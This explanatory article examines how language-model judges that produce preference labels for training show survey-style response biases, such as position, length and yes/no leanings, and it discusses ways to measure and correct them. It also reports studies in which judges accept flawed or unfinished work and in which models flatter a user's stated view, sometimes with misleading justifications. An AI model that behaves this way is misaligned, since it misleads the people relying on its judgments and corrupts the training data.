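# Survey response biases in preference labels produced by language models

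## What is a model-generated preference label, and why compare it to a survey answer?

A preference label is a record that one response to a prompt is better than another, or a score from which such a record can be derived. Developers collect these labels in large numbers and use them to adjust a language model, after it has learned to predict text, so that it writes the kind of answer the labels favour. People supplied the labels at first, but language models now supply many of them because a model can compare two responses for a small fraction of what a human judgment costs.

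Survey researchers have known for decades that the form of a question changes the answer. Some respondents say "yes" whatever the statement, some favour an option because of its place in the list, and an earlier question can alter the answer to a later one. These are response biases, systematic shifts in answers caused by something irrelevant to the question's subject. If a language model has similar biases when it produces preference labels, they enter the data used to train the next model.

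The judge is the model that compares or scores responses, and its rubric is the written criteria and score descriptions it receives. The policy is the model being trained. Many developers also place a reward model between the judge and the policy. The reward model learns from preference labels to give any response a numerical score.

### One label from prompt to policy

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) describes a labelling procedure in enough detail to follow a single label through it. People do the labelling in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older method, while RLAIF uses a model instead. The labelling model was PaLM 2, from a Google model family that is now several generations old.

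Their main task was summarisation. The judge compared two summaries of a Reddit post, such as one about whether to send birthday wishes to a former friend. The prompt began with instructions, sometimes followed by a few solved examples. The post and the two summaries, numbered 1 and 2, came next, followed by a last line, "Preferred Summary=", for the judge to complete. The instructions were either a short request to pick the better summary or a longer rubric that defined coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. In some runs, the judge first wrote out its reasons, and the researchers pasted these into the prompt before asking for the verdict.

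A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Lee and colleagues took the probabilities of "1" and "2" and rescaled them to sum to one, which is a softmax over the log-probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "1" has probability 0.63 and "2" has 0.27. Rescaled, they become 0.7 and 0.3. The researchers then swapped the two summaries and repeated the query, because the order can affect the model's choice. Suppose both tokens now get 0.5 after rescaling. Summary A, which originally came first, averages 0.6 over the two orders, so the stored label is [0.6, 0.4].

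To get from such labels to scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that each response has a hidden value r, and that the chance of preferring A to B depends only on the difference between the two values:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Equal values give σ(0) = 0.5, a lead of one unit gives about 0.73, and a deficit of one unit gives about 0.27. In the introductory textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) traces the field's origins partly to economics, philosophy and optimal control.

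When a label names a winner w and a loser l, training adjusts the reward model to make −log σ(r_w − r_l) small on average over the dataset. With a soft label such as [0.6, 0.4], the loss weights both outcomes. If d is the gap r_A − r_B, the loss is −[0.6 log σ(d) + 0.4 log σ(−d)], which is lowest when σ(d) = 0.6, or d is about 0.41. If the researchers had kept only the first order, with its label of 0.7, the same formula would have pulled the gap towards 0.85. In practice, a reward model fits thousands of labels at once, so no single label determines a score.

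In reinforcement learning, the policy then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Some developers skip the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the pairs themselves, replacing r with a scaled logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model. Lee and colleagues also tried a version in which the judge rated each new response from 1 to 10 during training. They averaged the ten possible scores, weighted by the judge's probability for each, so an even split between 7 and 8 gave 7.5. They then rescaled the average to lie between −1 and 1.

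The labels were good enough to train on. People preferred summaries from the policy trained on AI labels to those from the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the policy trained on human labels, a difference that was not statistically significant. With its best prompt, the judge agreed with human preferences in 78% of cases, while earlier researchers had reported that human labellers agreed with each other 73–77% of the time. This comparison slightly favours the judge, because Lee and colleagues tested it only on summaries about which the human labellers had been confident. The agreement rate also doesn't show whether the judge's mistakes in the other 22% of cases are scattered or all in the same direction.

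### AI feedback in 2025 and 2026

In *Lecture 7* of a 2026 course that accompanies his textbook, Lambert says that AI feedback became the default after some early debate. He estimates that one human preference costs one to ten dollars or more, while an AI preference costs less than a cent. Academic studies find that AI preferences do about as well as human ones, yet leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. A chapter summary from Lambert's publisher, Manning, describes mixed pipelines in which people label the hard or sensitive cases and models produce most of the labels.

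The typical judge today is a strong general-purpose model. Specialised judge models exist, but Lambert finds few of them in published training recipes, since the leading general models have already been trained heavily in judging. A judge in 2026 may also be given far longer instructions than the one-sentence request in the short RLAIF prompt. Constitutional AI, an early and influential method, gives the judge a written set of principles to base its preferences on, and newer pipelines use a rubric written for a particular task or even a single prompt. Each added criterion, example or score description is more question wording that could change the answer.

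### What survey methodology has to offer

Survey methodologists organise their subject around total survey error, a framework that treats every stage of a survey as a possible source of error. Its two branches are measurement, which concerns whether the answers are right, and representation, which concerns whether the right people gave them. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026), in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, apply both branches to labelling. A wrong answer corresponds to a wrong label, the effect of an interviewer to the effect of an annotator, and the choice of whom to interview to the choice of who labels and which items to label.

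*Total Evaluation Error* adapts the framework to language models. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) applies it to 141 items from a safety benchmark, scored by three judges. Differences between the judges made up 43.8% of the variance in scores, and a further 16.7% came from judges differing on particular items. Prompt wording contributed less than 0.5%. These shares describe how much scores vary, so they would not reveal a mistake that all the judges made.

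Survey researchers divide the process of answering a question into four steps, which Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) describe in *Position*, a paper that introduces survey methodology to machine-learning researchers. The respondent understands the question, recalls what is relevant, forms a judgment, and reports it by fitting it to one of the options. Errors can occur at any step. The respondent may understand a word in the question differently from its writer, recall only the most recent facts, or find that none of the options fit. People also move backwards through the steps, as when the list of options changes how they interpret the question.

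Doing all this properly takes effort, and many respondents take shortcuts. *Satisficing* means giving the first acceptable answer instead of working out the best one. Eye-tracking studies have found that some respondents don't read every option in a list, and respondents take more shortcuts as a questionnaire gets longer. Eckman and colleagues describe acquiescence (agreeing with a statement whatever it says) and straightlining (choosing the same position on every row of a grid) as more extreme forms of satisficing. A model could make the same mistakes for other reasons, so similar errors don't show that it is doing anything like saving effort.

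Survey researchers also distinguish noise, or random error, which scatters answers in no consistent direction, from bias, or systematic error, which pushes them one way. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) gives the example of a biased model that always scores higher than human annotators do. The distinction matters for preference labels. Suppose that 80% of careful verdicts would favour A over B, and that a tenth of all verdicts flip at random. The share for A falls to 74%, but A still wins, and more labels would make that clearer. If the judge instead favours longer responses and B is longer, B may win, and collecting more labels from the same judge only makes the wrong result look more certain. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) makes the same point about business research: systematic errors in model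 annotations can exaggerate or even reverse a relationship in the data, whereas random errors would mostly weaken it.

Lambert reports a rule of thumb from the early debates that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI preference data has low noise and high bias. The rule is based more on folklore than measurement, and survey researchers would dispute that human data has low bias. But it fits how labels are collected, since a large human dataset mixes the habits of many people, while a single model judge may label an entire AI dataset.

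### Setting a judge beside a respondent

Eckman and colleagues start from the observation that labelling data looks much like answering a web survey. In both tasks, the respondent reads a prompt and picks from a closed set of answers. The question may be factual (is there a bicycle in this photo?) or a matter of opinion (which response is most helpful?), and they class feedback for reinforcement learning as opinion. Survey answers to opinion questions are less stable than answers to factual ones, because people often have no settled view and form one on the spot from whatever cues are available.

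Kern and colleagues randomly assigned people to different versions of a form for labelling tweets. When the form asked about hate speech and offensive language on two separate screens instead of one, people flagged more of both, and models trained on those labels performed better. Survey designers would have predicted this, because respondents give more thought to separate yes/no questions than to a list of boxes to tick.

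Nearly all of the paper is about human labellers. In a few sentences at the end, Eckman and colleagues argue that models learn from human data and so can display many of the same biases. This is a reason to look for the biases in model judges, but it doesn't establish which ones they have.

| In a survey | In a labelling run | Where the parallel is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Respondent | Judge | One judge can answer every item, each time with no memory of the others |
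| Questionnaire | Prompt and rubric | The prompt also contains the responses under comparison |
| Answer options | "1" or "2", or the points of a score scale | Researchers can often read the probability of every option |
| Sample of people | Choice of judge or judges | No population stands behind the choice of a model |
| Estimate for a population | Policy that learns from the labels | The aim is good behaviour on new prompts |

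A deeper difference is that a survey answer is meant to be true of the respondent, while a label is meant to be true of the item. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) write a survey answer as the respondent's true value plus an error. Someone who watched three hours of television a day may report two hours on one occasion and four on another. For labels, they split the error into parts due to the item's difficulty, the annotator's stable tendencies, and variation from one occasion to the next. With one judge and fixed settings, the variation between occasions can be very small. The judge's stable tendencies then affect the whole dataset, with no other annotators to offset them.

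Survey researchers measure the effect of a question's wording on people with a split-ballot experiment, in which they give different versions to random halves of a sample. They split the sample because a person who has answered one version will remember it when answering the other. A model judge has no such memory, so researchers can give it both versions of every item.

Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, write that prompting a language model "closely resembles administering a survey". They had seven models label the 3,000 tweets from the earlier experiment with people, under twelve task designs, three times each. The designs used the same definitions but varied whether the two questions came together (and in which order) or separately, whether tweets were presented singly or in batches of six, and whether the model also had to give a confidence score.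 Median agreement between repeated runs of the same design was 0.91 on the kappa scale, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Between different designs, it was 0.76. Batching alone lowered the share of tweets labelled offensive by 5.9 percentage points on average.

The models were also more sensitive to task design than people were. The standard deviation of the estimated rates across designs was about 5.6 percentage points, compared with roughly 3 across the five versions of the human form, although the two sets of versions were not identical. A developer who checks a judge by running the same prompt again would miss nearly all of this variation. Asking the models how sure they were did not help much, because their stated confidence tracked agreement with their own repeated runs more closely than agreement with people. The result is consistent with the tiny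 share of variance that the safety-benchmark study attributed to wording, since Reiter and colleagues changed the structure of the task and kept the definitions the same.

### Form bias and feature bias

Position bias is the best-known failing of model judges. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) defines it as favouring a response for its order instead of its quality. It is a form bias, meaning a response bias caused by a question's wording, order, scale or surrounding text. When Lee and colleagues had model judges compare pairs of summaries in both orders, the largest judge chose the same position both times in 18% of pairs, and the smallest did so in 56%.

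If a judge gives the first response an advantage b, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability that it picks that response as σ(r_first − r_second + b). Its more likely choice changes with the order whenever the two responses differ in value by less than b, so the percentage of flipped verdicts depends on how closely matched the pairs are as well as on the judge. With b = 0.5 and a true lead of one unit for A, the judge picks A with probability 0.82 when A is first and 0.62 when it is second. The average, 0.72, is close to the 0.73 that an unbiased judge would give. Asking in both orders and averaging is a form of counterbalancing.

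A *feature bias* is a preference for an irrelevant property of the response itself, such as its length. Swapping the order of the responses doesn't correct a judge's preference for longer ones, because their lengths stay the same. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) describes length bias as a tendency to favour longer responses whose quality is no better, and tests for feature biases by altering one irrelevant property of a response while preserving its quality. A test for form bias instead keeps the responses fixed and alters the question. People have feature biases too. When Lee and colleagues adjusted statistically for length, the win rate of their policy trained on AI labels fell from 71% to 59%.

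Survey methods mainly fix bad questions, so they help most with form bias. But the two kinds of bias interact. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) added distracting features to lower-quality responses to test whether they would sway judges. Preferences flipped in about 35% of cases when the judge compared two responses directly, and in 9% when it gave each an absolute score. The features attracted judges in both formats, but how often they decided the outcome depended on the format.

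### What other tasks reveal about labels

Much of the research on response bias in language models uses opinion polls or content classification. How well its findings apply to preference labels depends on what those tasks have in common with preference labeling.

An opinion item asks a model whether it agrees with a statement, such as one about taxes. It has no correct answer, and the model may have no stable view to report. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) made the same kinds of change to opinion items and to questions with a correct answer, using four model families. They measured consistency, the share of versions of a question that produced its most common answer. It averaged 0.849 for questions with a correct answer and 0.787 for opinion items. Shuffling the options reduced consistency to 0.485 and 0.328 respectively, while replacing words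 with near-synonyms left it above 0.93 for both. An effect found on opinion items is therefore good evidence that a model can be swayed, but it doesn't reliably show how far the model would be swayed when one of two responses is plainly better.

Some preference labels resemble answers to opinion questions, and others resemble answers to exam questions. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* describes developers turning to preferences "when there is no right answer", such as when judging which of two poems is better. That comparison is close to an opinion question. When one of two responses contains a factual or arithmetic error, the comparison is closer to an exam question, and results from opinion questions probably overstate the risk of response bias.

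Classification resembles preference labelling more closely in one respect, since the judge assesses a text and is not asked about itself. But the judge usually classifies one text at a time, and many of the biases found this way are shifts in a threshold. For example, a change of format may make the model more likely to call a text offensive. Such a shift may not affect a preference label. If a change of wording adds the same amount to r_A and r_B, the difference r_A − r_B does not change, and neither does the probability of preferring A. The shift matters when it affects the two responses unequally, or when it pushes both scores to the top of a scale and turns a real difference into a tie. A classification result therefore applies to preference labels only if there is some reason to expect one of these effects.

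Studies in which a judge compares responses need no such argument, but they also have limits. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared four judges and found a length bias in three of them but not in the fourth, Skywork. Even a familiar bias like this therefore has to be measured again for each new judge.

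## Do models lean towards "yes", as people do?

Acquiescence, or agreeing regardless of content, is one of the best-documented response biases in people. Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, reviewed several ways of measuring it. Across ten studies, an average of 52% of people agreed with an assertion, while 42% disagreed with its opposite. If people answered by content alone, the two figures would match. Across seven studies, 22% agreed with both a statement and its reversal, while 10% disagreed with both. In another eight studies, an average of 14% more people agreed with an assertion than chose that view when asked to pick between two. Krosnick puts the overall effect at about 10%.

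Psychologists usually explain acquiescence by an agreeable personality, and sociologists by deference to an interviewer of higher status. Krosnick also attributes it to satisficing. People tend to look first for reasons to agree, and a tired or unmotivated respondent may stop before looking for reasons to disagree.

Survey designers have two standard remedies for the tendency to agree. The first is to reverse some of the items, so that a questionnaire contains both "I enjoy socializing" and "I don't enjoy socializing". Reversing the scores on the reversed items and averaging all the scores then cancels out a constant pull towards agreement. This works better for a group than for an individual, since someone who agrees with both statements gets a middling score that may be far from their real view. The second remedy is to offer alternatives, as in "Is the weather good or bad?" instead of "Is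 the weather good?". Respondents then have no statement to agree with, but the order of the alternatives can affect their choice.

### Asking models to agree and to disagree

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five models nine classification tasks on legal texts, seven in English, one in German and one in Polish. The models ranged from the small Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o, and newer models have since replaced them all. Braun phrased each two-answer question in five ways. For a contract clause, Braun's neutral version was a question about what kind of clause it was, with "Valid" and "Void" as the options. The other four were yes-or-no questions: whether the clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, "don't you agree" that it was valid, and whether the model disagreed that it was valid.

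A model that leans towards "yes" should choose "valid" more often when asked whether it agrees than when offered the two alternatives. In English, all five models did the opposite. GPT-4o chose the second alternative for 37% of the neutral questions but answered "no" to 63% of the plain yes/no questions, although the two answers mean the same thing. When the question was "Do you disagree?", "no" meant that the clause was valid, yet four of the five models still answered "no" more often than they had chosen the second alternative in the neutral version. Braun concluded that the models were biased towards "no", whether it expressed agreement or disagreement. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern.

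Two features of the design make this conclusion doubtful. Every yes/no prompt told the model to answer "Yes" or "No", in that order, so a bias towards the last option would look the same as a bias towards the word "no". The comparison for the "disagree" questions is also odd, because it sets "no" answers, which there mean "valid", against neutral answers that mean "void".

A more direct test compares the "agree" and "disagree" questions with each other. If a respondent answers by content, the two "yes" rates should add up to 100%. In Braun's English counts, Llama-3.1-8B answered "yes" to 67% of the "agree" questions and 59% of the "disagree" questions, a total of 126%. The totals for Mistral, Gemma and the larger Llama model lie between 120% and 130%, and GPT-4o's is 98%. By this measure, four of the five models lean towards "yes". Models that handle the word "disagree" badly could produce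 similar totals, so this doesn't prove acquiescence either, but it does show that the apparent direction of the bias depends on the baseline.

Other studies also disagree about the direction of the bias. In *Correcting Negative Bias in Large Language Models through Negative Attention Score Alignment*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2025) found that models leaned towards negative answers when making yes/no decisions in complex reasoning tasks. In *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025) found that models gave more negative judgments of value statements and the sentiment of texts when offered a two-way choice than when using a continuous scale. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that, on logic questions, some models lean strongly towards "yes" and others lean strongly towards "no".

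### Separating the pulls on a single answer

When a model answers "yes" to "Do you approve?", it endorses an action, produces the word "yes" and often picks the option printed first. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) uses a set of questions designed to separate these three things. The experiment tested ten frontier models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, some at several reasoning settings, for a total of 23 configurations. These answered about 1.35 million prompts in the summer of 2026. The prompts used twenty moral dilemmas, each a choice between breaking a moral rule for the greater good and keeping to the rule. The main analysis uses eighteen of them, because two dilemmas about a vet led some models to refuse.

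Huang first measured each model's *stance* on each dilemma without asking a yes/no question. The model rated how acceptable each of the two courses of action was, on scales that varied in length, direction and wording. The stance was the difference between the two average ratings.

Next came pairs of questions that differed in one word: "Do you approve" of the rule-breaking course, and "Do you oppose" it. Let p₊ be the probability that the model favours this course when "yes" is the answer that favours it, and p₋ the same probability when "no" is. Then

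z = p₊ + p₋ − 1 and b = p₊ − p₋.

Here z estimates the model's stance, from −1 to +1, and b measures its lean towards "yes". If a model answers "yes" to "Do you approve?" 90% of the time and "no" to "Do you oppose?" 50% of the time, then z = 0.9 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.4 and b = 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. An unbiased model with the same stance would favour the course 70% of the time in both versions, so z would still be 0.4 but b would be 0. A model that always answered "yes" would have p₊ = 1 and p₋ = 0, so z = 0 and b = 1. Krosnick's human averages of 52% and 42% give b = 0.10, and Braun's counts give values of 0.20 to 0.30 for the four models that lean towards "yes".

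Huang also swapped the printed order of "yes" and "no" to separate the effect of the word from the effect of its position. The swap reverses the sign of the position effect but doesn't change the word effect, so the average of the two values of b gives the word effect, and half their difference gives the position effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had b = −0.91 when "yes" came first, so it almost always answered "no" to both questions. The word effect was −0.70 and the position effect was −0.21, a pull towards the option printed last. With "no" printed first, the position effect would favour "yes", and b would be −0.70 + 0.21 = −0.49.

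In a yes/no question, the word "yes" always expresses the affirmative verdict, so the share of the bias attributed to the word could come from either the word or the verdict. To separate them, Huang used letters for the answers, such as "A" for yes and "B" for no. Eight versions of the test varied the verb, the meaning of the letters and their order independently. A model shows what Huang calls *verdict attachment* if it favours whichever letter means "yes", even when the letters are swapped and the question is reversed.

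| Model, reasoning off | Ordinary reversal test | Word | Position | Verdict attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

GPT-5.6-Luna looks like one of the least biased models on the ordinary test, and Sonnet 4.5 looks like the most biased. But Luna had the largest verdict attachment, while Sonnet 4.5's was indistinguishable from zero.

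Reversing the question misses this kind of bias because it never separates the affirmative verdict from the word "yes". Changing "approve" to "oppose" changes which course a "yes" supports, but "yes" is still the affirmative answer, so the test measures only the sum of the model's pull towards the affirmative verdict and its pull towards the word "yes". If the first is +0.4 and the second is −0.4, the sum is zero and the model passes. Replacing the words with letters leaves only the first pull. Huang's results don't directly show such a cancellation, and Luna's preference may instead arise only when a letter has to stand for an answer. Either way, a judge that passes a test with "yes" and "no" may still be biased when the answers are letters or codes.

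Luna's preference persisted when Huang replaced A and B with numerals, signs and other labels, but it depended on how the question was reversed. When Huang rewrote the whole question to ask about the opposite course, instead of swapping one verb, Luna's +0.42 fell to +0.13, with a confidence interval that included zero. A pull of −0.29 away from "yes" also appeared where there had been almost none. The +0.42 therefore reflects one form of reversal rather than a fixed trait. Sonnet 4.5's strong lean towards "no" remained after the rewriting, at −0.96. But its original −0.91 is based on only 42.6% of the planned sets of answers, because many replies could not be scored, and the missing sets may have been different.

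Every configuration had at least one pull whose confidence interval excluded zero, and 20 of the 23 still did after a stricter correction for the number of comparisons. The large number of calls makes the estimate in each cell precise, but the conclusions are still based on eighteen dilemmas.

Reasoning reduced some of the biases. When Sonnet 4.5 reasoned before answering, its result on the ordinary test moved 0.70 closer to zero. Luna's verdict attachment fell from 0.42 to 0.32 and then 0.22 as its reasoning setting rose, but its score on the ordinary test barely changed. A developer who relied on that test would have missed both the original problem and the improvement. Requesting reasoning didn't always produce it. At a low setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning on 96.5% of calls.

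### Why close decisions are more exposed

The size of b depends on the dilemma as well as the model. Huang describes this with the same sigmoid function that the Bradley-Terry model uses:

p₊ = σ((θ + m)/s) and p₋ = σ((θ − m)/s),

where θ is the stance, m is the model's susceptibility to the form of the question, and s sets how gradually its answer changes as the stance changes. Take m = 0.2 and s = 0.3 as invented values. For a dilemma on which the model is evenly divided (θ = 0), p₊ is 0.66 and p₋ is 0.34, so b is 0.32. With a strong stance of θ = 0.8, the probabilities are 0.97 and 0.88, and b shrinks to about 0.08.

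A small average bias can therefore mean either that the form of the question has little effect on the model or that the test contained few close decisions. Gemini 3 Flash had a near-zero result on the ordinary test, but only three of the dilemmas were close decisions for it. There is some reason to expect the moral results to apply to preference labels too because, as with position bias, the form of the question is most likely to decide the label when two responses are close in quality, as they often are when both come from the same policy.

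### Letting the model answer in its own words

Huang's main remedy was to remove the answer options. The model read the dilemma and said in its own words what it would do. A second model, which didn't judge the dilemma, recorded which course the first had chosen, or that it had made no clear choice.

Models could have avoided making a decision, but they rarely did. Across 21 configurations, two recording models from different families both found a decision in 97.5% of 23,035 responses. The recording models agreed on 99.3% of the responses that both scored, and all 159 disagreements were about whether the response had made a decision at all. Changing the order of the options shown to the recording model reversed none of 2,257 decisions. The recorded decisions also correlated strongly with the stances from the rating scales, with a median correlation of 0.87.

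A preference judge could work in the same way, explaining in prose which response is better while a second model records the choice. This requires an extra model call for every label. It may also be harder than with moral dilemmas, where the two courses of action are easy to tell apart by description. A judge comparing two similar essays may have to call them "the first" and "the second", which could reintroduce position bias. The method also corrects only biases that come from the form of the answer, so if the judge favours long responses, the second model will still record that preference.

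### Correcting the probabilities of "yes" and "no"

When researchers can read a model's token probabilities, they can correct a lean without changing the question. In *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2025) tested 16 open-weight models on simple questions, such as whether an iguana basks in the sun. The correct answer was "yes" for half the questions and "no" for the other half, so a model that gave one answer more often was biased. When given no examples, all four model families leaned towards "yes" on one set of questions, but three of them leaned towards "no" on the other set. Bhatt and Ivanova wanted to know whether people lean towards "yes" because of social pressure or because they hear "yes" more often than "no". They took the models' inconsistency as a sign that the human bias is mainly social.

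The first correction measured how probable "yes" and "no" were without a question, then subtracted this from the model's answers. It often overcorrected, and in one condition it reversed the average bias and doubled its size. The second correction used questions from the same dataset and removed nearly all of the bias, and accuracy rose slightly on average.

The second method subtracts each answer's average log-probability from its log-probability on a new question. Suppose that on a balanced set of questions the log-probability of "yes" averages −0.5 and that of "no" averages −1.1. On a new question, the model gives "yes" −0.7 and "no" −0.9, so it would answer "yes". After subtraction, "yes" has −0.2 and "no" has +0.2, so the answer becomes "no", because "yes" was ahead by only 0.2 on this question, compared with 0.6 on average.

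Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) tested 12 newer open-weight models in a follow-up, *RBCorr*, and found that about 100 balanced questions were enough to calculate the correction. On one set of reading-comprehension questions, the correction raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 59% to almost 88%. But a correction calculated for one model or prompt format worked well for another in only about 10% of cases, and one calculated on a different dataset worked in 22%. A developer who changes the judge or its prompt therefore needs a new correction.

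A balanced set is easier to build for pairwise comparisons. If the judge answers both "Is A better than B?" and "Is B better than A?" for every pair, half of the correct answers are "yes" regardless of which response is better, leaving ties aside. To balance a set of pass/fail questions, someone must first establish which responses deserve to pass.

### Judges that accept flawed work

Model judges often approve bad work, which may seem surprising if models often lean towards "no". *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested judges on feedback about 366 faulty programs written by high-school students. The judges recognised more than 96% of valid outputs but fewer than 25% of invalid ones. In *ChartJudgeBench* (2026), where judges check code meant to reproduce a chart, LLaVA-Critic-R1 accepted 98.1% of correct attempts but rejected only 9.4% of incorrect ones.

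Stronger judges lean towards "yes" less strongly. In *OSReward* (2026), which tested judges of agents that carry out tasks by operating a computer, wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one overall and by about two to one among the strongest judges. Every judge's most common error was accepting an unfinished task. In *SLMJury* (2026), 60–65% of the errors made by the three best small judges were acceptances of a wrong answer. Shares like these depend partly on the test set, since a set with more wrong answers gives a judge more chances to accept one. Separate rates for good and bad work, like those in *Beyond Consensus*, avoid this problem.

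*Beyond Consensus* calls the pattern "agreeableness bias", but a judge can also accept flawed work because it doesn't notice the flaw. Reversing the question would distinguish the two causes. Suppose a judge answers "yes" to "Is this solution correct?" for 75% of flawed solutions. If it has missed the flaws, it should also answer "no" to "Does this solution contain an error?" about 75% of the time. Then p₊ and p₋ are both 0.75, and b is zero. If it tends to agree with whatever the question suggests, it might instead answer "yes" to the second question 75% of the time, which gives b = 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. Reversing the question would help with acquiescence, but a judge that can't find the error needs more ability, more time or a reference solution.

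### Pass/fail rubric items

A rubric often breaks a judgment into separate criteria, each of which the response passes or fails. In *Autorubric* (2026), a software framework for such evaluations, the judge marks a criterion MET if what it describes is present in the response and UNMET if it is absent, with a third option for cases the judge can't assess. Positive criteria describe desirable features, and negative criteria describe mistakes. MET on a negative criterion therefore counts against the response.

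Negative criteria resemble the reversed items of a questionnaire and can help show why a judge's scores are wrong. A judge that favours MET will be too generous on positive criteria and too harsh on negative ones, whereas a judge that overlooks mistakes will be too generous on both. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), every criterion had a positive weight, so a pull towards MET and a generous reading of the response would have had the same effect. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) used mostly negative criteria. Four of its five judges gave higher scores than human experts did, which suggests that they missed mistakes. The fifth, GPT-5.4, was slightly stricter than the experts.

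Mixing positive and negative criteria helps preference labels less than reversed items help surveys. Suppose a judge wrongly marks a fifth of absent features as MET. With ten positive criteria worth one point each, a response that meets eight of them scores 8.4 on average, and one that meets four scores 5.2. The gap shrinks from 4 points to 3.2, but the better response still scores higher. If half of the criteria were negative, false marks would also subtract points. This would shift both scores together, but the gap between them would still be a fifth too small.

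A pull towards MET is more dangerous when it is uneven. If judges are most easily swayed on close decisions, as Huang's models were, the pull will be strongest on borderline criteria. For example, one response might clearly meet six of ten positive criteria and clearly fail the other four, for a score of 6. Another might clearly meet four and be borderline on six, each of which an unbiased judge would mark MET 30% of the time. Its expected score is 4 + 6 × 0.3 = 5.8. If the pull raises that 30% to 50%, the expected score becomes 7 and the preference reverses. A vague response that half-satisfies many criteria could win this way.

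To measure the pull towards "yes", a developer would have to word the same criterion both ways, such as "The answer cites a source" and "The answer fails to cite a source". Ordinary negative criteria usually describe different faults instead of reversing a positive criterion. Huang's results also suggest testing with the labels the judge will use, since a judge that is balanced between "yes" and "no" may not be balanced between MET and UNMET.

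### "Is A better than B?"

A pairwise comparison can also be asked as a yes/no question. If a judge answers "yes" to "Is A better than B?" 90% of the time and "no" to "Is B better than A?" 50% of the time, averaging the two gives A a preference of 0.7, while the first question alone would have given 0.9. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a label of 0.7 corresponds to a gap of 0.85 between the two responses' scores, and a label of 0.9 to a gap of 2.2.

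If a developer decides at random which response to call A, acquiescence favours each side equally often and mostly adds noise. If A is always the new policy's response and B is always a fixed reference, every label is biased in favour of the new policy. This could happen in any pipeline that asks whether a new response improves on an old one.

Reversing the question from "Is A better than B?" to "Is B better than A?" causes two complications. When the responses are equally good, "no" is the right answer to both versions, so two "no" answers may mean a tie. The reversal also changes which response comes first in the question. Asking "Is A worse than B?" would keep the order fixed, but negative words cause difficulties of their own.

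Most labelling prompts avoid acquiescence by asking which response is better, as Lee and colleagues did. Like survey questions that offer a choice between stated alternatives, these prompts give the judge no statement to agree with. Acquiescence is therefore mainly a concern for pass/fail criteria and for questions that ask whether a particular response is the better one.

### Agreement with a question and agreement with a user

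Sycophancy is the tendency to side with a view that a user or an authority has expressed. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identifies it by comparing a model's answer to a neutral prompt with its answer when the prompt includes someone's opinion. Sycophancy was more common on subjective tasks and when the opinion came from an authority. Reasoning generally reduced it, but the model sometimes wrote a misleading justification for the answer the user wanted.

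Acquiescence, unlike sycophancy, can occur when nobody has stated an opinion. Huang's prompts contained no opinions, so Luna's verdict attachment was not sycophancy. The two biases can also conflict. If a user writes that A is the worse response and the judge must answer "Is A better than B?", acquiescence favours "yes" and sycophancy favours "no".

Researchers don't always distinguish sycophancy from acquiescence. *The Yes-Bias in LLM Reasoning* uses "sycophancy" for failures in two mathematical settings, grading solutions and attempting self-contradictory problems. GPT-5.2, at a high reasoning setting, showed this behaviour on 36% of the contradictory problems. A model that tries to solve an impossible problem has accepted a false premise, which is closer to acquiescence if the user hasn't expressed an opinion.

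Acquiescence and deference to the user's opinion also need different remedies. Reversing the question can cancel acquiescence, but the user's opinion stays in the prompt and favours the same response in both versions. A developer can remove an opinion about which response is better before the judge sees it, but not an opinion that is part of the request, as when a user asks for comments on a plan and adds that it is sure to succeed. The judge has to read the request to evaluate the responses, and may then prefer the one that agrees with the user.

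## Does the order of the answers on offer change which one is chosen?

Asking a judge to choose between alternatives avoids acquiescence, but the alternatives have to appear in some order. In *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*, Krosnick and Alwin (1987) used a split-ballot experiment to study how order affects people's answers. The experiment was part of the 1984 General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults. Respondents read a card listing thirteen qualities of a child and chose the three most desirable. Two-thirds saw the list in its standard order, and the rest saw it in reverse.

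Honesty was chosen by 65.7% of respondents when it was third on the standard card, and by 48.4% when it was third from the end. The share choosing good manners fell from 26.4% when it was listed first to 10.1% when it was listed last. The assignment was not perfectly random, since the people who saw the standard card were better educated, but Krosnick and Alwin think this made the effect look smaller than it was.

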